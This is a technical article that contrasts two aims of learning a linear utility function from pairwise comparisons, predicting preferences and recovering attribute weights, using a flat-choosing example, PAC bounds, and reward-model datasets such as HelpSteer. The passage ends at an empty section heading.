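# Predicting pairwise preferences and recovering utility weights: two learning aims and when they come apart

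## Two aims when learning a utility function from comparisons

Most people find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than to give either one a score. Preference learning turns such answers into a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to the options a person prefers. Economists fit utility functions to choices between cars or ways of getting to work, and recommendation services fit them to customers' tastes. Developers of language models fit one, called a reward model, to human judgements of a language model's replies, and train the language model to score well on it.

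A learner that works from a person's comparisons between options can aim either to predict which option the person would prefer in new pairs or to recover the weight the person puts on each attribute. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, treat these as separate goals with separate measures of error. They find that a learner can sometimes predict preferences easily but be unable to recover the weights.

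### Choosing a flat

Suppose a person judges flats by size and quiet, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The person's utility function is a weighted sum of the two, with true weights w* = (0.7, 0.3). Flat A is large and noisy, with attributes (0.9, 0.2), and flat B is small and quiet, with attributes (0.4, 0.8). A has utility 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69 and B has utility 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.52, so the person prefers A.

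Subtracting B's attributes from A's gives the difference vector Δ = (0.5, −0.6), so A is larger by 0.5 and less quiet by 0.6. The margin is the difference in utility, w*·Δ = 0.35 − 0.18 = 0.17. The learner sees the two flats and the answer, but not the margin. The answer "A" still implies that 0.5 times the weight on size exceeds 0.6 times the weight on quiet. If the two weights sum to 1, the weight on size must be above 0.545.

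Nothing changes in principle with m attributes instead of two. Ge and colleagues also allow a known function to compute the attributes from a raw description of the option, so the utility must be linear in the attributes but need not be linear in raw quantities such as square metres or decibels.

### Answers with noise

People do not always answer the same question the same way. A random utility model allows for this by adding a random term to each option's utility at the moment of comparison. The person picks the option with the larger total, so only the difference between the two random terms affects the answer. Let F(z) be the probability that this difference is below z. Then the person prefers A to B with probability F(w*·Δ). The function F, called the noise law, turns the margin w*·Δ into a probability. Ge and colleagues assume F is symmetric, F(z) + F(−z) = 1, so when the margin is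 zero, the person picks each option with probability 1/2. Error-free answers are the special case where the random terms are zero.

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed an early version in 1927. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, an observer reacts to each specimen, such as a sample of handwriting, through a "discriminal process". If one specimen seems better than another, the observer's two discriminal processes are different, "at least on this occasion". The model now named after Thurstone and Mosteller uses Gaussian noise. If each flat gets its own Gaussian term, the difference between the terms is also Gaussian, and its variance is the sum of theirs, as *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) sets out. If each term has a variance of 1, the person chooses A about 55% of the time at the margin of 0.17.

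The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, instead uses the logistic function, so the probability of preferring A is 1/(1 + e^(−margin)), which is 54% for a margin of 0.17. It too comes from a random utility model, which adds an independent random term from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, to each flat's true utility u to get a total V. Then e^(−V) behaves like the waiting time for a random event that occurs at rate e^u, and the flat with the higher total has the shorter wait. The probability that one of two such events comes first is its share of their combined rate, so A is preferred with probability e^0.69/(e^0.69 + e^0.52). Dividing the numerator and denominator by e^0.69 gives the logistic function of the margin.

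Under either law, the better flat wins more than half the time. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) proves this for a family of noise distributions that includes both. With enough repetitions, the majority answer therefore indicates the true order, though a margin of 0.17 requires quite a lot of repetitions.

### Two measures of error

Ge and colleagues measure prediction by the error e1, which is the probability that the learned utility orders a pair of options differently from the true utility, when the pair is drawn from some distribution. Because e1 compares the learned utility with the true one and not with the person's next noisy answer, a learner with e1 = 0 can still predict answers wrongly. It would always predict A over B, but under the Bradley–Terry model the person would choose B 46 times in 100.

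The recovery error is e2 = ‖ŵ − w*‖_p^p, the p-th power of the ℓp distance between the learned weights ŵ and the true weights w*. With p = 2, this is the sum of the squared errors in the individual weights.

e1 depends on a distribution of pairs and e2 does not. Suppose the learner settles on equal weights, ŵ = (0.5, 0.5). For p = 2 the estimation error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, whatever flats anyone compares. The prediction error could be almost anything:

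- If the attributes of both flats are independent and uniformly random between 0 and 1, equal weights put 6/49 of the pairs in the wrong order, about 12%.
- If all the flats are equally quiet, size alone decides and the error is 0.
- If every pair sets a flat that is larger by 0.5 against one that is quieter by more than 0.5, the error is 100%. The person wants the larger flat every time, and equal weights favour the quieter one every time.

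A small e2 does not guarantee a small e1 either. The estimate ŵ = (0.69, 0.31) is nearly right, with e2 = 0.0002. But suppose every pair consists of one flat that is larger by 0.35 and another that is quieter by 0.8. The true margin is 0.005 in favour of the larger flat and the learned margin is 0.0065 in favour of the quieter one, so every prediction is wrong. The person loses almost no utility from each mistake because the flats are nearly tied, but e1 counts all wrong predictions equally.

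### Fixing the units of utility

e2 has no meaning until we fix the units of utility. Adding 5 to the utility of every flat gives A 5.69 and B 5.52, but changes no answers. Bunch (1991) makes the general point in *Estimability in the Multinomial Probit Model* that observed choices reveal only differences in utility and leave its scale undetermined. A weighted sum with no constant term rules out the added constant, because a flat with 0 on both attributes then has utility 0.

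Scale is more troublesome. Without noise, weights of (7, 3) give the same answers as (0.7, 0.3) on every pair. The squared distance between the two is about 47, so if a person's weights were (0.7, 0.3), a learner that returned (7, 3) would have a very large e2 even though it captured the person's preferences perfectly.

*When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (Gao, 2026) groups together parameter values that imply the same distribution of data. A normalisation picks one representative from each group and adds no information. In models of choice between two options, ratios of weights and choice probabilities are the same throughout a group, so they can be estimated from data. Levels of utility vary within a group, so any single figure for them depends on the normalisation.

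Distances between weights also depend heavily on the scaling convention. Compare two people who hardly care about size, with weights (0.02, 0.98) and (0.01, 0.99). The Euclidean distance between them is 0.014. Another common convention fixes the first weight at 1 and expresses the others relative to it. The same two people then have weights (1, 49) and (1, 99), which are 50 apart. Gao shows that this convention inflates distances without bound as the first weight approaches zero.

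Ge and colleagues require the weights to be non-negative and to sum to 1, and the flat-hunter's weights meet both conditions. If the answers are error-free, fixing the sum at 1 is only a convention. Requiring non-negative weights, however, assumes that nobody prefers a smaller or noisier flat when other things are equal.

When choices are noisy, requiring the weights to sum to 1 limits how consistent those choices can be if the noise law is also fixed, as it is in their set-up. Margins then cannot exceed 1, and the standard logistic function of 1 is 0.73, so someone choosing between the best and worst conceivable flats would still take the worst 27% of the time. Describing a more consistent person requires less noise or larger weights. With weights of (7, 3) and the same logistic law, the person chooses A over B 85% of the time instead of 54%. The ratio of the weights describes what the person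 values, and their overall size describes how consistently the person acts on it.

### ℓ1 and ℓ2 distance

The choice of p matters too. The ℓ1 distance adds up the absolute errors in the weights, and the ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance. For (0.5, 0.5) against (0.7, 0.3) they are 0.4 and 0.28. Because e2 takes the p-th power, a target of e2 = 0.01 with p = 2 is a target of 0.1 for the distance itself. (Some results use another yardstick, the covariance seminorm, which counts each direction by how much the compared pairs varied along it.)

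Ge and colleagues work mainly with ℓ2 and note that their results carry over to other values of p, because all these norms are equivalent in a space of m dimensions. Equivalent norms differ by at most a constant factor, but that factor can be large. The ℓ1 distance is between 1 and √m times the ℓ2 distance, and √m is about 1.4 for two attributes and 10 for 100. With 100 attributes, an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 therefore guarantees only that the ℓ1 distance is at most 1, and the ℓ1 distance between two sets of normalised weights is never more than 2. Guaranteeing an ℓ1 distance of 0.1 would require an ℓ2 distance of 0.01. If the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, as it often is, this takes 100 times as many comparisons as reaching an ℓ2 distance of 0.1, or m times as many in general.

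The ℓ1 distance is useful because it connects recovery to prediction. No entry of Δ exceeds 1 in absolute value, so the learned margin of a pair differs from the true margin by at most the ℓ1 distance between the weights. The learned utility therefore correctly predicts every pair whose true margin is larger than that distance. Accurate predictions do not guarantee accurate weights, as the example of the equally quiet flats shows.

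### What "learnable" means

Ge and colleagues define when either aim is achievable by adapting the "probably approximately correct" framework, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A class of utility functions is learnable if some algorithm, given enough independently drawn comparisons, has probability at least 1 − δ of returning a utility function with error at most ε, for any chosen ε and δ. With e1, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the returned function must make at most 5 wrong predictions per 100 pairs in at least 99 out of 100 repetitions of the learning process. The class is efficiently learnable if the number of comparisons needed grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the number of attributes. Efficiency here refers to the number of questions the person answers, not computing time.

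The definition is demanding because the number of comparisons must suffice for every distribution of pairs, so a single distribution on which learning fails is enough to refute learnability. This requirement is harder to meet under e2 than under e1. Under e1, training and test pairs come from the same distribution. If that distribution yields only equally quiet flats, the learner finds out nothing about the value of quiet, but doesn't need to know it to predict the test pairs. Under e2, the same ignorance counts fully as error. Part of the gap between prediction and recovery is therefore built into the definitions, and it is fair to ask which definition suits a given purpose.

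### What each aim is for

Ge and colleagues motivate e1 by noting that people usually use a utility function to rank things. A site that sorts new listings for the flat-hunter needs to get the order right for listings like those it has already shown, but it doesn't need the number 0.7 to do this.

Prediction also requires fewer assumptions. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, point out that research on recovering the scores in a Bradley–Terry model assumes that true scores exist, but that actual comparisons come from sources as different as human annotators and AI labelling systems, which may have no such scores. They instead target the probability that one response beats another, which is well defined either way. Predictions can also be checked by holding back some of the answers, predicting them and counting the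 mistakes, whereas estimated weights can't be checked this way because the true weights are never observed. Gao similarly advises economists that the safest quantities to report are observable ones such as choice probabilities.

Recovering the weights matters when new options differ from the old ones. Suppose that in the flat-hunter's city quiet always comes at the expense of size, so that the two attributes sum to 1 in every flat on offer. Any weights that favour size then predict every answer perfectly, so (0.95, 0.05) does as well as the person's own weights, (0.7, 0.3). A new development breaks the pattern and offers a choice between (0.6, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9). The person prefers the second flat, 0.62 to 0.57, but the weights (0.95, 0.05) give the first a higher utility and so predict the wrong choice.

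The same concern arises in reward learning, where the learned function scores an agent's actions in different situations. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) lists uses for a recovered reward function, including transferring behaviour to new environments, inferring preferences and designing rewards. It identifies the main obstacle as the number of functions that can fit the data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) observe that several reward functions often fit equally well even with unlimited data, and they analyse which later uses this ambiguity affects.

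*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a lemma on how wrong a learned reward can be when the data reveal only an action's average reward over the states it may lead to. If the agent moves to an environment where actions have different consequences, the learned reward for those actions could be anything, even though it was indistinguishable from the true reward in training. This is a worst case for one kind of data, and comparisons of flats are simpler, but the mechanism is the same as in the new development.

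Weights also serve as an explanation. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Shapira and colleagues (2024) ask whether one can "understand or imitate" a policy maker's rationale from past decisions. These are different aims. Imitating the policy maker only requires reproducing the decisions, but a citizen who wants to know how much the policy maker cares about the worst-off needs the parameter itself.

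A program that optimises the learned utility over a large set of flats will tend to choose flats whose attributes the learned weights overrate, and these may be nothing like the flats the person compared. The true utility lost by acting on the learned utility is called the regret, and a low e1 on ordinary pairs does not by itself limit it.

Statisticians have long had a version of this argument. *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011) says that explanatory modelling tries to minimise bias in order to represent the underlying theory as accurately as possible. A forecaster can accept some bias in exchange for steadier estimates, so a model that is wrong about the mechanism sometimes forecasts better. But *Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation* (2022) defends using "predictive performance" to judge "parameter recoverability" in Bayesian generalised linear models, a family that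 includes logistic regression, provided the model is consistent with the true causal structure.

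## Error-free answers about pairs where one option is better on every attribute

When a person's answers contain no errors, predicting them is an easy, standard problem in learning theory, but recovering the weights from the same answers can be impossible. The difference in difficulty is greatest when one option in every pair is better on every attribute, for example when one flat is larger and quieter than the other.

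### Prediction as learning a halfspace

An error-free answer depends only on the sign of the margin w*·Δ. Each pair can be represented as a point, its difference vector Δ. The points with zero margin form a hyperplane through the origin, which is a line for two attributes and a plane for three. The person prefers the first flat for all points on one side and the second flat for those on the other. Each side is a halfspace, so the learner learns from each answer whether a known point lies in an unknown halfspace. The prediction error e1 is the probability that a new point lies in either the learned halfspace or the true one, but not both.

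Finding weights that fit the answers is easy too. Every answer gives a linear inequality in the weights, as the answer "A" did for flats A and B. Linear programming finds weights that satisfy all the inequalities. Ge and colleagues also list the perceptron and the support vector machine, two classic methods for separating points with a hyperplane.

*Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) gives a short argument for why weights that fit the old answers should predict new ones when the number of candidates is finite. Suppose the learner considers only 101 values for the weight on size, from 0.00 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01. A candidate that gets more than 5% of pairs wrong fits n random comparisons with probability at most 0.95^n. For n = 185 that is 0.00008, so the chance that any of the 101 candidates is this inaccurate and still fits every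 comparison is at most 0.8%. The argument works for any distribution of pairs.

Real weights vary continuously, so there are infinitely many candidates. Blumer and colleagues replace the number of candidates with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d, the largest number of points that the candidates can label in every possible way. For halfspaces bounded by a hyperplane through the origin, d is the number of attributes m. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, any candidate that fits the sample has error at most ε if the number of comparisons is at least the larger of (4/ε) log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε). With two attributes, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is about 2,570 comparisons. This figure is conservative because the bound holds for every distribution and every learner that fits the data.

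Ge and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that a number of comparisons of order (m + log(1/δ))/ε is enough. They cite Blumer and colleagues, whose bound is slightly weaker because it multiplies the dimension by log(1/ε). Hanneke removed the logarithm in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) with an algorithm that takes a majority vote among many candidates, but such a vote need not correspond to any single set of weights. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues then proved in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020) that the support vector machine, which returns a single halfspace, also achieves the bound without the logarithm. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues had already proved in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* (1989) that no algorithm can improve on this order. Theorem 1 therefore gives the right order for a well-chosen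 algorithm. Its main claim, that prediction is efficiently learnable, also follows from the older bound, which is polynomial even with the logarithm.

All this assumes that some set of weights fits every answer. A person could answer without error and still not have a linear utility function, perhaps because quiet matters more to them in a large flat. The learner can then only aim for the best linear approximation. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies error-free labels that no candidate fits perfectly. It cites an earlier result that if two candidates can disagree on infinitely many points, as halfspaces can, the number of examples must grow at least as fast as 1/ε², where ε is the excess error over the best approximation. Halving ε then takes four times as many comparisons instead of twice as many.

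### Pairs that reveal nothing about the weights

Flat C has attributes (0.8, 0.6) and flat D has (0.5, 0.4), so C is both larger and quieter. With the true weights (0.7, 0.3), C has utility 0.74 and D has 0.47. With the reversed weights (0.3, 0.7), they have 0.66 and 0.43. C has the higher utility under any non-negative weights that sum to 1, because no term of w·Δ is negative and at least one is positive. If all pairs are like this, a learner that settles on (0.3, 0.7) predicts every answer correctly, even though its squared distance from the true weights is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. More comparisons of this kind won't bring it closer to the true weights, because it already predicts their answers.

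Ge and colleagues use such pairs to prove that error-free answers about randomly drawn pairs do not always let a learner recover the weights (Theorem 8). Their proof uses a distribution of pairs in which one option is always better on every attribute. The answers are then the same whatever the true weights are, so the learner's guess cannot depend on them, though it may depend on chance.

Consider two people, one who cares only about size, with weights (1, 0), and one who cares only about quiet, with weights (0, 1). Their weights are √2 apart, so by the triangle inequality every guess is at least √2/2 from the weights of at least one of them, which is a squared error of at least 1/2. So for one of the two people, the algorithm has a squared error of at least 1/2 in at least half of its runs. If ε and δ are both below 1/2, the algorithm fails however many comparisons it is given.

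The theorem is stated for all ε and δ between 0 and 1, but the proof doesn't establish this, and the claim is false for two attributes. The guess (0.5, 0.5) has a squared error of 2(w₁ − 0.5)², which never exceeds 1/2, so a learner that ignores the data succeeds for any ε of 1/2 or more. With m attributes, equal weights have a squared error of at most 1 − 1/m, so this guarantee covers fewer values of ε as m grows. The claim can also fail when δ is large. A learner that picks the weight on size at random from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 will be within 0.1 of the truth at least one time in five, which is enough for ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.8. But learnability requires success for every ε and δ, so failure below 1/2 rules it out.

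The result depends on the assumption that no weight is negative. If the learner allowed for people who dislike large flats, then choosing C over D would rule some of those people out. The result also depends on the answers being free of error. If the person sometimes chose D by mistake and the learner knew the noise law, the learner could use the frequency of the mistakes to infer something about the margin and hence about the weights.

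### When informative pairs are rare

If we add a pair with a trade-off, Δ = (0.3, −0.6), the true margin is 0.21 − 0.18 = 0.03, so the person takes the larger flat. The learner can infer that 0.3w₁ > 0.6(1 − w₁), so the weight on size is above 2/3. This answer rules out (0.3, 0.7) and two thirds of the possible range. If the learner now guesses the middle of the remaining range, a weight of 5/6 on size, its squared error is at most 0.056. Before this answer, any guess could have had a squared error of 0.5 or more.

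Suppose that only 1 pair in 1,000 is like this and that in all the others one flat is better on both attributes. A learner trained without the rare pair might get it wrong every time, but that would add only 0.1 percentage points to its prediction error. The learner needs about 3,000 comparisons to have a 95% chance of getting the rare pair at least once, because 0.999^3,000 is about 0.05. Until that pair appears, the comparisons provide no new information about the weights.

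If the rare pair comes up once in a million comparisons, ignoring it adds at most 0.0001 percentage points to the prediction error, but finding it takes about 3 million comparisons. So no fixed number of comparisons is enough to recover the weights under every distribution, even if we leave out distributions with no informative pairs. Prediction doesn't have this problem because not knowing about a kind of pair raises e1 only in proportion to how often that kind comes up.

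### The version space

The set of weights consistent with all the answers so far is called the version space. With two attributes it starts as the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and with three it starts as a triangle. For each pair, the weights that would make the two options tie form a hyperplane. An answer shows which side of that hyperplane the true weights are on, and the learner discards the weights on the other side. If one option is better on every attribute, the hyperplane misses the segment or triangle, so the learner discards nothing.

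To guarantee a squared error of at most ε, the learner needs a guess that is within √ε of every point left in the version space. For ε = 0.01 and two attributes, the remaining range for the weight on size can be at most 0.14 wide. After the pair above, that weight lies between 2/3 and 1. Suppose the next pair has Δ = (−0.2, 0.6) and the person chooses the first flat, which is smaller and quieter. The weight on size must then be below 0.75, and a guess in the middle of the remaining range has a squared error of at most 0.0035. These two questions are enough to guarantee an error below 0.01, which no number of questions like C against D could do.

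Both of those pairs were close calls for the person, with margins of 0.03 and 0.04. This is expected, because only a pair with a margin of at most 0.1 can distinguish two sets of weights at an ℓ1 distance of 0.1. A passive learner must wait for such pairs to come up, but a learner that chooses its own questions can try to cut the version space through the middle with each one.

Recovering the weights requires pairs that involve trade-offs and that cut the range of possible weights at different points. Ge and colleagues' second counterexample is a distribution that produces the same pair every time. If that pair is A against B from the earlier example, the first answer shows that the weight on size is above 0.545, and later answers add no information. Any guess then has a squared error of at least 0.10 for some of the weights that are still possible.

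With three attributes, even varied cuts can fail to determine all the weights. Suppose the person also cares about light, but the two flats in each pair always get the same amount of it. Every cut then passes through the corner of the triangle where light has all the weight. The version space shrinks to a sliver running from that corner to the opposite edge, so the learner learns the ratio of the weights on size and quiet but nothing about the weight on light.

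### How common these pairs are

If attributes vary independently and continuously, the probability that one of two random options is better on all m attributes is 2^(1−m), which is 1/2 for two attributes, 1/8 for four and about 1/500 for ten. Such pairs are more common if options that are good on one attribute tend to be good on others, for example if flats in newer buildings are both larger and quieter.

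These pairs are also more common when each attribute takes only a few values, as in many surveys. *Detecting dominance in stated choice data and accounting for dominance-based scale differences* (Bliemer, Rose and Chorus, 2017) reports how often one option is at least as good as the other on every attribute. This happens in 87.5% of all possible pairs when there are two attributes with two values each, and in 30.1% when there are four attributes with four values each.

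Survey designers usually remove such questions because they regard the answers as uninformative, but some include one to check that people are paying attention. Bliemer and colleagues describe a Danish study of travel time and cost that asked nine questions, one of which had an option that was both faster and cheaper, and discarded all the answers of anyone who failed to choose it. *The role of sigmoidoscopy in colorectal cancer screening* describes a survey with eight real choices between screening tests and one pair in which one test was clearly better. An answer to such a question tests the assumptions that people prefer more of each good attribute and answer without error, but it doesn't show how they trade one attribute off against another.

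In data for training language models, the attributes are qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, measured how often one reply to a question is better on some qualities and the other reply is better on others. In the HelpSteer dataset this happened in 12% of pairs with three qualities and 18% with five. In the remaining pairs, more than 80% of the data, an overall judgement would be the same however the person weighted the qualities. In the BeaverTails dataset, by contrast, helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in 54% of pairs.

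Developers have a reason to avoid the conflicting pairs. When Li and colleagues trained models on data with 0%, 30%, 60% and 90% conflicting pairs, more conflict led to worse results on both qualities. But with fewer conflicts, models trained for different weightings of the two qualities also became more alike. They suspect this was because the data had become less varied. A more direct reason may be that the simplest training method they describe uses a weighted sum of separate losses for each quality. If the qualities agree on every pair, those losses are identical, so changing the weights has no effect.

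In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue against indiscriminately discarding conflicting pairs. They found that doing so can lose useful information and leave the trained model worse aligned. Their method collects a separate answer for each quality, so it never has to infer the weights from overall judgements. A learner that sees only overall judgements would lose more from discarding conflicting pairs, because they are the only ones whose error-free answers depend on the weights.

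## Error-free answers about pairs that differ in all directions

If the compared pairs differ in all directions, a learner that predicts error-free answers well must also have nearly the right weights. This relationship is strongest when every direction of difference is equally common, and it weakens gradually as some directions become more common than others.

### The wedge between two hyperplanes

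Each weight vector has a zero-margin hyperplane perpendicular to it. Two weight vectors w and w′ order a pair differently exactly when Δ lies on the positive side of one hyperplane and the negative side of the other. With two attributes, the hyperplanes are lines, and the disagreements fill two opposite wedges between them. With more attributes, w and w′ disagree when the projection of Δ onto the plane containing them falls in one of these wedges, because the part of Δ perpendicular to that plane changes neither margin.

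The flat-hunter's weights (0.7, 0.3) and equal weights disagree when one flat is larger and the other is quieter by 1 to 2.33 times as much. Flats A and B, which differ by (0.5, −0.6), are such a pair. When one option is better on every attribute, as in the counterexample of Ge and colleagues, Δ never falls in a wedge where two sets of non-negative weights disagree.

The prediction error e1 is the probability that Δ falls in either of the two opposite wedges where w and w′ disagree. Suppose Δ is rotationally symmetric, so that all directions are equally likely. Each wedge spans the angle θ between w and w′, so together they cover 2θ of the 2π radians in a full turn. Their probability is therefore θ/π, as *Self-Directed Linear Classification* (2023) notes for points spread uniformly over a sphere. The weights (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5) are 21.8 degrees apart, so equal weights get 21.8/180,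 or 12.1%, of the pairs wrong.

The same formula converts a prediction error into an error in the weights. A 1% error means that the angle between the learned and true weight vectors is 1.8 degrees. If both vectors have length 1, the distance between them is 2 sin(0.9°), about 0.031. The flat-hunter's weights sum to 1 instead, and a learner with a 1% error must give size a weight between 0.682 and 0.718. For m weights that sum to 1, the distance is at most √m times the sine of the angle. With 100 attributes, a 1% error therefore guarantees only that the distance is at most about 0.31.

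### Log-concave distributions

The link holds even without perfect symmetry. Balcan and Long (2012), in *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions*, prove that the probability of the wedge is proportional to the angle, up to constant factors, for all isotropic log-concave distributions. A density f is log-concave if its logarithm is concave, meaning that f(λx + (1−λ)y) ≥ f(x)^λ f(y)^(1−λ) for any points x and y and any λ between 0 and 1. Such a density cannot have two separate peaks, and its tails fall at least exponentially. Gaussian and logistic distributions are log-concave, as is the uniform distribution over any convex set. A distribution is isotropic if its mean is zero and its covariance matrix is the identity, so its variance is 1 in every direction.

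Comparisons fit this class quite well. If the two flats' attributes are drawn independently from the same log-concave distribution, their difference has mean zero and is also log-concave. *An example of a non-log-concave distribution* (2025) gives a case where the difference is log-concave but the original variables are not, so requiring log-concave differences is slightly weaker than requiring log-concave attributes.

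Balcan and Long show that a large angle forces a large error by projecting Δ onto the plane of the two weight vectors. The projection of an isotropic log-concave distribution is also isotropic and log-concave. In two dimensions, its density is above some positive constant everywhere within 1/9 of the origin. The two wedges cover an area of θ/81 inside that disc, so their probability is at least a constant times θ.

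The converse, that a small angle gives a small error, requires a limit on the wedges' probability far from the origin. A point in a thin wedge can have a large margin only if it is far from the origin, and the exponential tails make such points rare. The other points in the wedge lie in a band around the hyperplane. The band's width is proportional to θ and the density across it is at most 1, so its probability is also at most a constant times θ.

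The constant in the first argument is below one in a million, so a 1% error is compatible with any angle. The actual constant can be much larger. If size and quiet are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the differences are log-concave and have equal variance in all directions. A thin wedge then has a probability of between 0.309 and 0.333 per radian, depending on its direction, compared with 1/π ≈ 0.318 under perfect symmetry. This is why equal weights got 6/49 (12.2%) of uniformly drawn pairs wrong in the earlier example, almost the same as the 12.1% here.

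Balcan and Long extend their result to nearly log-concave distributions, such as a mixture of two log-concave distributions whose centres are not too far apart. *Sample and Computationally Efficient Learning Algorithms under S-Concave Distributions* (2017) extends the lower bound on the wedge to a broader class that includes some heavier-tailed distributions.

### The number of comparisons

Suppose the distribution is log-concave with mean zero and there are at least four attributes. Balcan and Long prove that every learner whose weights fit all the answers then needs only on the order of (m + log(1/δ))/ε comparisons to bring its prediction error down to ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For arbitrary distributions, only well-chosen algorithms reach this order. Balcan and Long also prove that no passive learner can improve on it for any log-concave distribution whose covariance matrix has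 full rank.

If the distribution is also isotropic, the same comparisons reduce the angle to order ε. Doubling the number of comparisons halves the angle and cuts the squared error of unit-length weights to about a quarter.

With two attributes and rotationally symmetric differences, each answer cuts the range of possible directions at a uniformly random angle. After n answers, the nearest cut on each side of the true direction is about π/n radians away on average, so the remaining range is about 2π/n radians wide. For n = 200 that is 1.8 degrees, which leaves a range of about 0.018 in the flat-hunter's weight on size.

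Recovering the weights takes fewer answers when they are sparse, meaning that the person cares about only s of the m attributes. Plan and Vershynin (2011), in *One-bit compressed sensing by linear programming*, study how to recover a vector from the signs of random measurements, which is mathematically the same problem. If the differences are Gaussian, a linear program recovers the direction of the weights to any fixed accuracy from on the order of s log²(m/s) answers. However, the number of answers grows as the fifth power of one over the permitted error.

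Balcan and Long's bound contains the factor 1/ε because, once the error is down to ε, only a share ε of new pairs can contradict the learned weights, so the learner waits about 1/ε comparisons for the next correction. The pairs that can contradict the weights lie in a thin wedge along the true hyperplane, and most of them compare options with nearly equal utility. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) also assumes error-free answers for most of its guarantees, but warns that human answers may be noisy, especially for such pairs. The assumption is therefore least plausible for the answers that refine the weights.

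### Stretching the differences

Balcan and Long's bound for prediction also holds when the distribution is not isotropic. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the differences, multiplying every difference by Σ^(−1/2) makes the distribution isotropic, and multiplying the weights by Σ^(1/2) leaves the margins unchanged. Predictions depend only on the transformed weights, so stretching the distribution does not make prediction harder. To recover the person's own weights, the learner has to undo the transformation, which magnifies errors in directions where the pairs varied little.

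For Gaussian differences, the prediction error e1 is exactly the angle between Σ^(1/2)w and Σ^(1/2)w′ divided by π, because the transformed differences are rotationally symmetric. Suppose differences in size have a standard deviation of 1, differences in quiet have one of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated. The weight directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, but multiplying by Σ^(1/2) turns them into (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), which are 0.57 degrees apart. A learner that weights size and quiet equally would therefore mispredict only 0.32% of the choices of someone who doesn't care about quiet.

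The two aims separate gradually as the spread in quiet shrinks:

| Standard deviation of differences in quiet (size = 1) | Error of equal weights for a person who cares only about size | Weights on size with at most 1% error when the true weight is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.68 to 0.72 |
| 0.3 | 9.3% | 0.65 to 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 3.2% | 0.57 to 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.32% | 0.22 to 1.00 |

The weights can still be recovered in every row, but this requires a lower prediction error and therefore more comparisons. To place the weight on size between 0.68 and 0.72, the error must be about 1% in the first row and 0.012% in the last. The last row therefore takes more than 80 times as many comparisons. With more attributes, the hardest direction to recover is the one in which the differences vary least, and the variance in that direction is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ.

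### Correlated attributes

Correlation stretches the distribution along a diagonal. Suppose differences in size and quiet are Gaussian with equal variance. The table gives the prediction error of two wrong guesses about the flat-hunter, whose weights are (0.7, 0.3):

| Correlation between size and quiet | Error of (0.5, 0.5) | Error of (0.95, 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| 0 | 12.1% | 11.2% |
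| −0.9 | 33% | 8.6% |
| −0.99 | 44% | 3.1% |

When size and quiet have a strong positive correlation, the larger flat is usually quieter too, so both guesses predict well. A strong negative correlation is close to the earlier case of a city where the larger flat is always noisier, so the answers show little more than that the weight on size is above 0.5.

Such correlations are common in data about language models. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had annotators rate replies from 0 to 4 on five attributes. Across replies, the correlation between helpfulness and correctness was 0.94, while that between helpfulness and verbosity was 0.06. Suppose the differences between replies were Gaussian with the same correlations and relative spreads. For a person who cared only about helpfulness, a learner that added an equal weight on correctness would get 5% of pairs wrong. One that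 added an equal weight on verbosity would get 17% wrong. Comparisons would therefore expose a mistaken weight on verbosity much sooner than one on correctness. (Two replies to the same prompt may be correlated differently from replies in general, so these figures are only a guide.)

The correlations also depend on which replies the developers collect. In the earlier HelpSteer dataset, helpfulness correlated at 0.85 with correctness and 0.26 with verbosity. Wang and colleagues think the link with correctness later grew because stronger models had made nearly all the replies coherent, so whether a reply was helpful depended on its factual accuracy.

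Survey designers can avoid most of this because they make up the options. *Hospital preferences of nursing students in Korea* followed guidelines under which attributes vary independently and the options in each question are about equally attractive. No correlation in its questionnaire exceeded 0.3. But its seven attributes allowed 288 possible hospitals, and the final questionnaire had 13 questions. If each question compares two hospitals, a person's error-free answers cut the set of possible weights only 13 times, and asking that person the same questions again adds no more cuts.

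### Gaps between the possible differences

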